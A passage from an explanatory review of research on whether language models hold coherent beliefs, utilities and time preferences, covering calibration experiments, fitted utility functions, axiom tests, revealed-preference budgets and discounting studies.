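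The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of being ill should equal the average of the chances with and without another feature, such as a symptom, weighted by how likely that feature is. The models' probabilities usually differed from this average by much more than a simple statistical model's did. The models whose actions best matched their stated beliefs were not necessarily the most coherent, so a Dutch-book test of coherence can't replace a test of whether actions follow beliefs.

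### Bad estimates or bad choices

The contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gives more favourable evidence that models act on their beliefs. A model received nine offers, one after another, each to write a short program. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Working code earned $1 and faulty code cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, and one that knew exactly what it could do would earn $0.50 per offer.

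Every model overestimated its chances of success, even when shown a record of its own failures. If a model estimates its chance at 0.8 and the true figure is 0.5, a contract that is worth nothing on average has an expected gain of $0.60 by the model's estimate, so accepting it is the right decision given that estimate.

To check whether the decisions followed from the estimates, the researchers looked for a cut-off probability above which the model accepted and below which it declined. They allowed a different cut-off for each level of profit so far, since a rational agent may become more or less cautious as its wealth changes. The models' decisions almost always fit these cut-offs.

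A cut-off also reveals something about utility, because at that probability the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far has a cut-off of 0.7. If $0 has a utility of 0 and a gain of $1 has a utility of 1, then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × U(−$1) = 0

so a loss of $1 has a utility of about −2.33. From utilities worked out in this way, which rose with profit, the researchers concluded that the models chose sensibly and lost money because their estimates were too high.

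This is probably right within limits, but the test was easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues'. Each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so the estimate was already in its context when it decided. The researchers had also switched off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. A model that accepts 95% of its offers will also fit a cut-off of zero at least 95% of the time, whatever its reasons for accepting them.

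Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to interpret. Over the nine contracts, it learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. But its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became hardly better at telling which tasks it could do. The researchers take this as a sign of strong risk aversion. Alternatively, the estimate the model acted on may have fallen further than the one it stated, in which case its decisions improved because its belief became more accurate. The contract experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it calculates utilities using the stated estimate as the model's belief.

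Estimates didn't reliably improve during longer tasks either. In another experiment, ten models tried to repair real software with up to 70 tool calls and re-estimated their chances after each one. If a model's estimates are accurate, their average over many tasks should match its success rate at every stage. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks where they would succeed. An agent like this might keep spending money on a failing project because each step seems to bring success closer.

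The flight task allows beliefs to be separated from choices more directly. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to decode beliefs about the traveller's preferences from inside the versions of Gemma that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They then gave these beliefs to an ordinary program that calculated the expected utility of each flight.

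The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with that program's recommendation 84% of the time. Calculating expected utility from the model's own decoded beliefs raised this only to 86%, so the model was already turning its beliefs into choices about as well as possible. Most of the remaining error was in the beliefs themselves, or perhaps in the probes' reading of them. The version trained on right answers agreed 69% of the time, and the same calculation raised this to 78%, so that model had useful information about the traveller that it didn't use.

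Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the beliefs directly, by replacing part of the network's activity with activity typical of, say, a traveller who strongly prefers cheap flights. The recommendation should then change in some cases and stay the same in others. Weighting both kinds of case equally, the Bayesian-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. When the researchers transferred beliefs from the first model to the second, the second model's figure rose only to 61%, so it needed both better beliefs and better use of them.

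Inaccurate estimates caused most of the losses in the contracts and most of the Bayesian-trained model's remaining errors. But bad choices can add to them. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a program that chose flights using a model's stated preferences generally did better than the model's own recommendations. A developer could therefore have an agent state its probabilities and use a few lines of code to do the arithmetic. For the heart patients, though, this could discard information that affected the agent's diagnoses but not its stated probabilities.

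## Preferences between uncertain outcomes

An agent with accurate probabilities must still decide how much it values each outcome. Its choice about the $250 offer depends on how much more it values $250 than $100, and an observer can predict its next choice only if that comparison stays the same across decisions. Researchers usually look for such values by having a language model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checking whether a single utility function fits its answers.

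### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each prompt, usually ten times, and swapped the two options. Models don't always give the same answer, so the result for each pair is a percentage.

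A random-utility model turns these percentages into utilities. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little around an average each time the model considers it. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, the variation follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the kayak's mean utility is 0.6 higher than a parrot's and both variances are 0.18, the expression in brackets equals 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

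The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some pairs, concentrating on those with similar estimated utilities. They tested the fit by using the utilities to predict choices in held-out pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted the held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

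A good fit shows that a model ranks outcomes fairly consistently. It doesn't test whether the model reasons by expected utility, since an agent can rank outcomes without weighing any probabilities.

### Lotteries and larger models

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o, and found that the more capable ones had more coherent preferences. Their answers were more decisive, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Among three outcomes picked at random, the largest models had cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that chose by coin toss.

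The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. But an agent can have complete preferences without being decisive. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it may choose each half the time.

The test of expected utility added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. It fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were any other outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 1.0 and $0 has −0.4, the lottery's utility should be 0.3. A model could easily fail this test, because the spacing between its utilities comes from how often it chooses one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing from choices between lotteries, and the two methods may not agree.

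The average error shrank as models became more capable, including for events with unstated probabilities. One such event is a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. This is good evidence of a trend towards expected utility, but any sensible agent would show some of this agreement, because it would value a lottery somewhere between the best and worst prizes.

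The utilities predicted free-form answers less accurately. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the one with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### What the averages hide

GPT-4o's choices between $3,000 and a car show why Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options. The model always picked option A, whether that was the money or the car. When the amount was raised to $10,000, it took the money in either order, and at $1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A when it has to choose. Averaging counts these choices as a 50% preference for each option, and the fitted utilities then match many models' preferences much better.

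But the three amounts are too far apart to show indifference. If GPT-4o also picked option A at $2,900 and at $3,100, it would have the kind of preferential gap Thornley describes, which no utility function can represent. The average would be 50% with or without such a gap.

Some models' choices depend so heavily on the order of the options that little else can be measured from them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a 2026 study of what models would pay for features such as a view, the small Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B showed less of this bias, and GPT-4o showed hardly any.

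Forcing a choice can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries using a five-point scale that included "No preference", and it chose that answer for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

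This doesn't settle which answer is the real one, because training may have taught the model to answer "no preference" on a sensitive subject. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues let 24 models give neutral answers or abstain when stating their values. This removed weak preferences, and the remaining ones agreed much better with the models' choices. So forced choices seem to mix real preferences with answers that mean very little.

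A model's answers can also vary without any change in its judgement. Models appear to favour "no" in moral dilemmas, where "no" is usually both a verdict and the last option printed. Huang (2026) varied the verdict and its position separately in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, and attributes the bias to order and wording rather than to any change in moral judgement.

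Mazeika and colleagues also checked for such effects by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. However, these checks compare averaged utilities, whereas an agent at work usually decides once, with the options in one order.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities affect models' behavior outside the questionnaire. They asked models to translate texts and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language-model judges compared work a model had done for an outcome it had ranked high with work it had done for one it had ranked low. The judges preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which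 is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, because the entries they wrote when urged to try hard won 77% of the time. They didn't ignore the promised outcome either, since work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. A model may well have doubted that any sponsor existed. Still, a utility function that predicts one kind of answer very well can evidently be useless for predicting how hard the model works.

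### Strong and weak preferences

*Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, by Nottingham, uses AI researcher Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist under reasonable changes in wording and context, and weak preferences, which appear in the average over many trials but flip when conditions change. Nottingham, who has tried to extract models' utility functions, argues that these functions don't help much in understanding models because so much depends on the prompt, the settings and chance.

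Chance alone is a poor reason to give up on utility functions. A person who orders coffee nine times out of ten and tea the tenth can still like coffee better, and economists have used random-utility models for such people for decades. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, point out that a language model picks its next token by the formula of a standard random-utility model:

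P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score the network gives to token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If "A" scores 2 and "B" scores 1, and no other token is likely, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

This answers the objection from randomness but not the one from context. The network calculates new scores for every prompt, so the formula would still hold if the scores for "coffee" and "tea" swapped whenever the prompt mentioned the weather. The formula fits any set of nonzero probabilities, just as any policy maximises some utility function over whole histories. A useful utility function has to stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

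Some changes to a prompt, such as an instruction to play a different character, should affect a model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes probes trained on the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to predict which tasks they would choose. The researchers found a direction in that activity that tracks a model's preferences as they shift between prompts. The model may therefore use the same mechanism for many different sets of preferences. If so, a utility function fitted to its choices describes the model in a particular role.

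### Improving an option a little

A model that prefers one option to another should also still prefer it when that option improves. If it would rather save ten lives than receive a horse, it should not choose the horse over saving twelve. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues into seven versions, ranked from worst to best, and kept only the sets whose ranking another model could reproduce. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

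When the researchers compared two versions of the same outcome directly, models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. When they compared versions of an outcome with unrelated outcomes, the share of choices in its favor rose without any reversal as the outcome improved in only 59.5% of cases. The researchers' lab, MINT, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which could not coherently weigh different levels of human happiness against the life of an alligator. Such a reversal creates a cycle in which the model prefers more happiness to less, less happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to more happiness.

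The measure is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a dip at about one step in twelve. This dip rate is easier to reconcile with the earlier finding of almost no cycles. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together, and a noisy agent is more likely to make mistakes when options are close.

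Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from scale, at least within one family of models. Extended reasoning usually helped.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Results also varied by subject. Reasoning models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data.

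### Testing the axioms one by one

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) has a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- Completeness. The model sees each pair of options in both orders and should make the same choice.
- Transitivity. The model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling a truth that causes a death. Its answers should not form a cycle.
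- Continuity. The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, it should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- Independence. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both gambles pay $10 otherwise.

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that didn't, across model families and sizes. In their main analysis, the researchers didn't fit utilities to models without reasoning because they consider those models too unreliable.

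The completeness test counts always picking A as a violation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference. The stricter interpretation is more convincing here because an indifferent model could have reported indifference.

The other two tests that involve chance, continuity and independence, are fairly easy. In both, the prompt instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain, so they measure whether it can pursue a given goal consistently, not whether it has stable preferences of its own. In the independence example, one gamble is also at least as good as the other in every outcome. Many people who would pass this test violate independence elsewhere. They prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though the second choice is the same as the first with every probability divided by four.

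Tak and colleagues also tested attitudes to risk by offering small open models, without a set goal, a choice between a sure amount and a gamble whose average payout was up to 15% higher or lower. Without reasoning, the models' choices often depended little on the average payout. Reasoning apparently led the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose mostly by average payout. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount. Its fitted utility was close to linear in money, it took stated probabilities almost at face value, and it showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

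This didn't survive a change of role. When the prompt told the model to act mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds.

Nearly all the models also avoided unknown odds, preferring to bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than from one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, which would violate Savage's axioms, but a model would make the same choice if it treated red as less likely than black in the second urn. Distinguishing the two explanations would require offering the same choice with a bet on black. One model, a version of Olmo3-7B, seemed to have no such aversion, but the researchers found that it was mostly following the order of the options.

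### Shopping on a budget

Economists learn little from a choice between two options, so they prefer to let people divide a budget. The shopper who bought the wrong amounts of paper and ink when prices swapped broke the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which is the condition in Afriat's theorem. Suppose an agent's purchases imply that it ranks basket x at least as high as basket y, either directly or through a chain of other baskets. GARP then requires that whenever the agent buys y, x costs at least as much as y.

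In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. According to Andrews, its average consistency score exceeded 0.997 in every area, where 1 is perfect, and was higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and few would call it more rational than a person despite these scores.

Part of the explanation is that each test involved only two goods. Suppose a shopper with the paper and ink budgets divides $10 at random each week. It contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good in both weeks. The probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. More weeks make the test harder, but a shopper following a simple rule such as "spend half on each" passes whatever the prices.

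With three or more goods, a shopper's purchases can form a longer loop of conflicts even when no two of them conflict, which can't happen with only two goods. Andrews therefore expects the test to be more demanding with more goods and more budgets, which are easy to try on a language model. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a profession, such as economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

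### Beliefs and values in the same purchase

An agent can pass GARP and still have no consistent combination of beliefs and values. Suppose the agent has $12 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains on a certain day and one that pays $1 if it stays dry.

| Offer | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
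| First | $0.50 | $0.50 | 14 | 10 |
| Second | $0.30 | $0.60 | 12 | 14 |

The agent's choices satisfy GARP. At the second set of prices, it could have bought the first basket for $10.20 but chose the second, so it seems to prefer the second. Its first purchase doesn't contradict that preference, because the second basket would then have cost $13, more than the agent had.

The agent's choices conflict when an observer tries to infer its beliefs about the weather from them. If each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the last, it should buy more rain tickets than dry tickets at equal prices only if it thinks rain is at least as likely as dry weather. When dry tickets cost twice as much as rain tickets, it should buy more dry tickets only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. It can't hold both beliefs without a new forecast between the two offers.

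The test by Echenique and Saito looks for every contradiction of this kind, including those that involve many purchases. Andrews proposes a score for the size of the contradiction, again with 1 as perfect, and this agent would get 0.86. An agent can fail the test without being confused, because it may enjoy risk or need money more when it rains. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows for the second possibility.

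Such a test would be a better way to find out whether agents reason by expected utility than most experiments so far. It examines beliefs and values together, and it doesn't rely on stated probabilities, which can leave out information that a model acts on.

### Taking money from an inconsistent agent

Inconsistent choices can cost money. A trader who bought each of the shopper's baskets of paper and ink in the week when it cost $8, and sold it to the shopper in the week when the shopper paid $10, would make $4 on $20 of sales. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that the inconsistencies of language models can be exploited with Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their cyclic preferences.

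A trader can profit from noise in an agent's choices even if the agent has a consistent utility function on average. Suppose an agent chooses a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time, and a trader repeatedly offers to swap the one it has for the other for a fee of one cent. A consistent agent would pay at most once. This agent will sometimes pay to give up the kayak by mistake and then pay again to get it back. If each decision is independent and the fee is too small to affect it, the agent loses about $2.69 over 1,000 offers.

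The remedy is to correct the model's answers before acting on them, as Chadwick and colleagues do to reduce such losses. A harness could ask the model nine times, varying the order of the options, and act on the majority answer. If the answers were independent, the agent would choose wrongly less than 1% of the time and lose about 15 cents. The utility function that researchers find only by averaging would then describe the agent's actions.

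## Choosing between rewards now and rewards later

An agent can value outcomes consistently but still be inconsistent about when it wants them. A rational agent may discount the future steeply or not at all, but it should treat a month's delay the same way whether the delay starts soon or far in the future. People often treat the two differently, and some language models' answers show the same pattern.

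### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Economists call discounting by a constant factor exponential discounting. For hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then levels off, a common formula is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a larger k means a more impatient agent. The table compares a hyperbolic agent, with a k of 0.1 per month, and an exponential agent, with a discount factor of 0.95 per month. The larger reward always comes 12 months after the smaller one.

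| Agent | When the $1,000 comes | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Now | $1,000 | $682 |
| Hyperbolic | In 24 months | $294 | $326 |
| Exponential | Now | $1,000 | $811 |
| Exponential | In 24 months | $292 | $237 |

The exponential agent prefers the $1,000 in both cases, because the extra 24 months reduce both values by the same proportion. The hyperbolic agent prefers the $1,000 if it is available now, but prefers the $1,500 if both rewards are delayed by another 24 months. Its preference switches when the $1,000 is 14 months away, at which point it values both rewards at $417.

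This agent would plan today to wait for the larger reward, then drop the plan within a year without learning anything new. This reversal costs it money. Suppose it owns a claim to $1,000 in 24 months. A trader offers to swap this for $1,500 in 36 months, for a fee of $20 today, and the agent accepts because it values the swap at $32. Two years later, the agent values the $1,500 claim at only $682, so it sells it back to the trader for $700. If it had never traded, it would have $1,000 then. An agent that foresaw its change of mind could refuse the first swap or make itself unable to sell later.

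A rational agent can also have a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose an agent discounts only because the payer might go bankrupt, and doesn't know how high that risk is. Risky payers tend to fail early, so those that survive are mostly safe, and the average chance of payment falls more and more slowly with time. With a suitable spread of possible risks, this chance exactly follows the hyperbola in the table. If the payer is still in business after 24 months, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the payer lasts another 12 months is then 3.4/4.6, or 74%, which makes the $1,500 worth $1,109, so the agent keeps waiting. A researcher has to repeat the question later to tell this agent from the one that loses money to the trader.

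### What models choose

In tests from 2023, GPT-3.5 took the earlier reward no matter how large the later one was, and GPT-4 was also less patient than people. Newer models gave different results.

Mazeika and colleagues offered models either $1,000 now or an amount between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, the delay halves the value of a dollar. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola fitted better as models got larger.

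This trend describes only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the rest. Every choice included money now, so the researchers didn't observe a reversal directly. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't show this. The hyperbolic agent in the table gives less weight to the future than the exponential agent for delays of up to about two years, and more for longer delays (14% against 5% at 60 months).

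Tak and colleagues found that the models' choices were much less orderly. They offered each model a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, then estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and on the premium, meaning how much larger the later sum was. A longer delay should require a larger premium. This held for Qwen3-8B, though it discounted little over short delays. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, longer delays required a smaller premium, even though this model had weighed probabilities almost perfectly in the same study. Most models, including several that reasoned before choosing, did not show the expected pattern. In some offers both rewards were delayed, which is necessary to test for preference reversals, but the fitted formula used only the gap between the two dates, so it couldn't detect them.

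A single sentence in the prompt can also change how steeply a model discounts delayed rewards. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented in some prompts and present-oriented in others. The instruction strongly shifted the choices of DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, the two models with the clearest reasoning abilities. The other models' choices changed much less, and some models, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

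The two responsive models were also more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster, which seems sensible. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3 8B's answers varied widely. The test may have made the models look more consistent than they were, because each model reported only the question at which it first switched to the later reward, so the test could not detect switching back and forth.

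### Two measurements of the same model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They summarised the answers with k, the daily discount rate in a hyperbolic model, where a lower k means more patience. In earlier research, people had a k of about 0.013. The models' values were three to eight times lower, ranging from 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin user. At the human rate, $100 in 100 days would be worth about $43 today, compared with about $86 at Claude's rate.

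The researchers then measured the same preference by raising or lowering the later sum in each of the 27 questions until the model changed its answer, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the questions, and its median k was 0.018. The model is slightly less patient than people by this measure, but about five times as patient as people by the questionnaire.

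Qwen3-4B did worse when it reasoned before answering, changing its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. It preferred $31 today to $85 in a week, partly because of "potential inflation", and still preferred the $31 when the later sum reached $620. In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but took the later sum when it rose to $925. It gave almost the same reasons both times, all of them for taking the money now. If $925 were its true point of indifference, its discount rate, k, would be 0.117, nine times the human figure.

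Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake in the same role. Offered $54 today or $54 in 117 days, it chose to wait, on the grounds that delay might help with impulse control. The usual discount curves don't fit that choice, because waiting brought no extra money. The choice may have come from text about addiction recovery in the model's training data.

The search used only two small models, but the results show why a low discount rate on a questionnaire is weak evidence of patience. A fixed list of 27 questions covers only a few amounts, and a model can answer them consistently without having a stable discount rate that would predict its answers to other questions.

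### Rewards that come too late

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models account for a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also stated a time horizon for the decision. With a horizon of one, two or five years, the larger sum can't arrive in time, so even a perfectly patient agent should take the $20,000. The table gives the percentage of choices for the larger sum. Both Qwen models answered without reasoning first.

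| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 50 | 82 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 53 | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 years | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 97 | 82 |

The first model's figures of about 50% reflect the order of the options rather than uncertainty. With horizons of one to five years, it nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. The original Qwen3-4B's choices changed more smoothly with the horizon but were wrong more often, because it increasingly favored the larger sum as the horizon grew, even when the horizon was still too short for that sum to arrive.

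The strongest commercial models, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The researchers argue that the Claude models followed a crude rule of taking the $20,000 whenever the horizon was under ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would do the same, since the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years. Moving that date to seven years would distinguish between the two explanations.

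Their other evidence is that the smaller Claude models' choices depended on the order of the options at 20 and 50 years. Both sums arrive in time at those horizons, so the deadline doesn't determine the answer and the model has to choose by preference. A model could understand deadlines perfectly and still have no firm preference between the two sums.

### Changing patience from the inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters. They copied internal activity from a prompt with one time horizon into the model as it processed a prompt with another, and measured how much the choice changed. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the second half of the network, and especially to one component in layer 24. A probe trained on layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term options with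 99% accuracy.

The model's internal activity arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its answer, this scale collapsed into a binary signal for the sooner or the later option. The model therefore held much more information about time than its choices reflected. For example, it could represent a two-year horizon and still pick a reward due in ten years because the prompt listed that reward first.

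The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity while it runs. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction made the model's open-ended answers focus on immediate problems. Steering had a much weaker effect at layer 26, where the probe worked best, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read isn't necessarily the best place to change it. Stronger steering damaged the text.

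The steering results are better evidence than questionnaire answers that something inside the model affects its choices about time. But the same layers carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so they aren't specific to patience. The researchers call the results suggestive, and they tested single answers, not long tasks. An agent that writes more strategically after steering may be no better at choosing the reward that arrives before its deadline.

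### Waiting and learning from experience

Someone answering a questionnaire decides about waiting once, whereas an agent on a long task has to keep waiting. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the original marshmallow experiments at Stanford, in which preschool children sat alone with a treat. They could have it at any time or wait for a larger reward, typically two treats.

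Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a version of the marshmallow test with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each simulated minute, the agent chose to eat the marshmallow for one point or to wait. An agent that waited 20 minutes got two points. Over 19,200 runs, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end and 12.5% ate at the first opportunity.

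The other 11.6% or so waited at first and ate later. Neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic discount curve can explain this, because the larger reward gets closer every minute while the smaller one stays the same, so waiting that was worthwhile at the start becomes even more so. Some of these agents could see that others had eaten, which made them more likely to eat as well. Chance may explain much of the rest. If agents that intend to wait have a 0.75% chance of eating by mistake each minute, about 13% of them will eat within 19 minutes. On a task with hundreds of steps, a similar error rate per step would make agents look severely impatient.

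Much of the impatience also came from the prompts. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings for sweets from the prompts, almost every agent waited. Requiring the agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

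An agent may also have to learn from experience that a large immediate reward leads to larger losses later. The Iowa Gambling Task tests this with four decks of cards. Two of them pay more per card but have penalties so large that they do worse in the long run. Suppose a tempting deck pays $100 a card but costs $1,250 on one card in ten, and a modest deck pays $50 a card but costs $250 on one card in ten. The tempting deck loses an average of $25 a card, and the modest one gains $25. But 59% of players who try five cards from the tempting deck will see no penalty, so it will seem to pay twice as much as the modest one.

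In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 80 rounds of this task with five models and 120 people. They changed the payoffs and wording so that the models couldn't rely on memory of the original task. The players didn't know the payoffs or the number of rounds, but the models saw a record of their earlier choices and results. All five models avoided the bad decks better than people did, and four came close to two standard algorithms for such problems. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

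The models also learned faster than people and stuck more closely to the deck with the best record. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two good decks about equally often, while each model favoured one of them. Both decks paid the same on average, but three models preferred the one with rarer penalties and two preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties.

The task requires little patience, though it is often described as a test of long-term over short-term thinking. Any penalty comes as soon as the card is drawn, and drawing a card doesn't change what the decks will pay later. Even an agent with a discount factor of zero would choose a good deck once it knew the averages. Patience matters only for exploring, when the agent accepts a possibly worse card now to learn something useful for later rounds. The results are therefore good evidence that models can learn average payoffs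 from a short, clear record, but only weak evidence of how they weigh delayed rewards.

### Imaginary money and real deadlines

A language model that chooses $100 today over $150 next year does not receive the money or wait for it. Its answer might express a preference, but it might also be a guess at what a person would say or a financial adviser would recommend. Qwen3-4B sounded more like an adviser when it justified its choices by citing liquidity and opportunity cost.

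Even real money would be a poor measure of patience for an agent that can borrow. Suppose an impatient agent can choose between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, and can borrow at 10% interest. It should choose the $1,500, borrow $1,000 today and repay $1,100 when the money comes. It then has $1,000 now and $400 in a year. Because its choice depends on the interest rate, a discount rate inferred from that choice would reflect the terms of the loan rather than the agent's patience.

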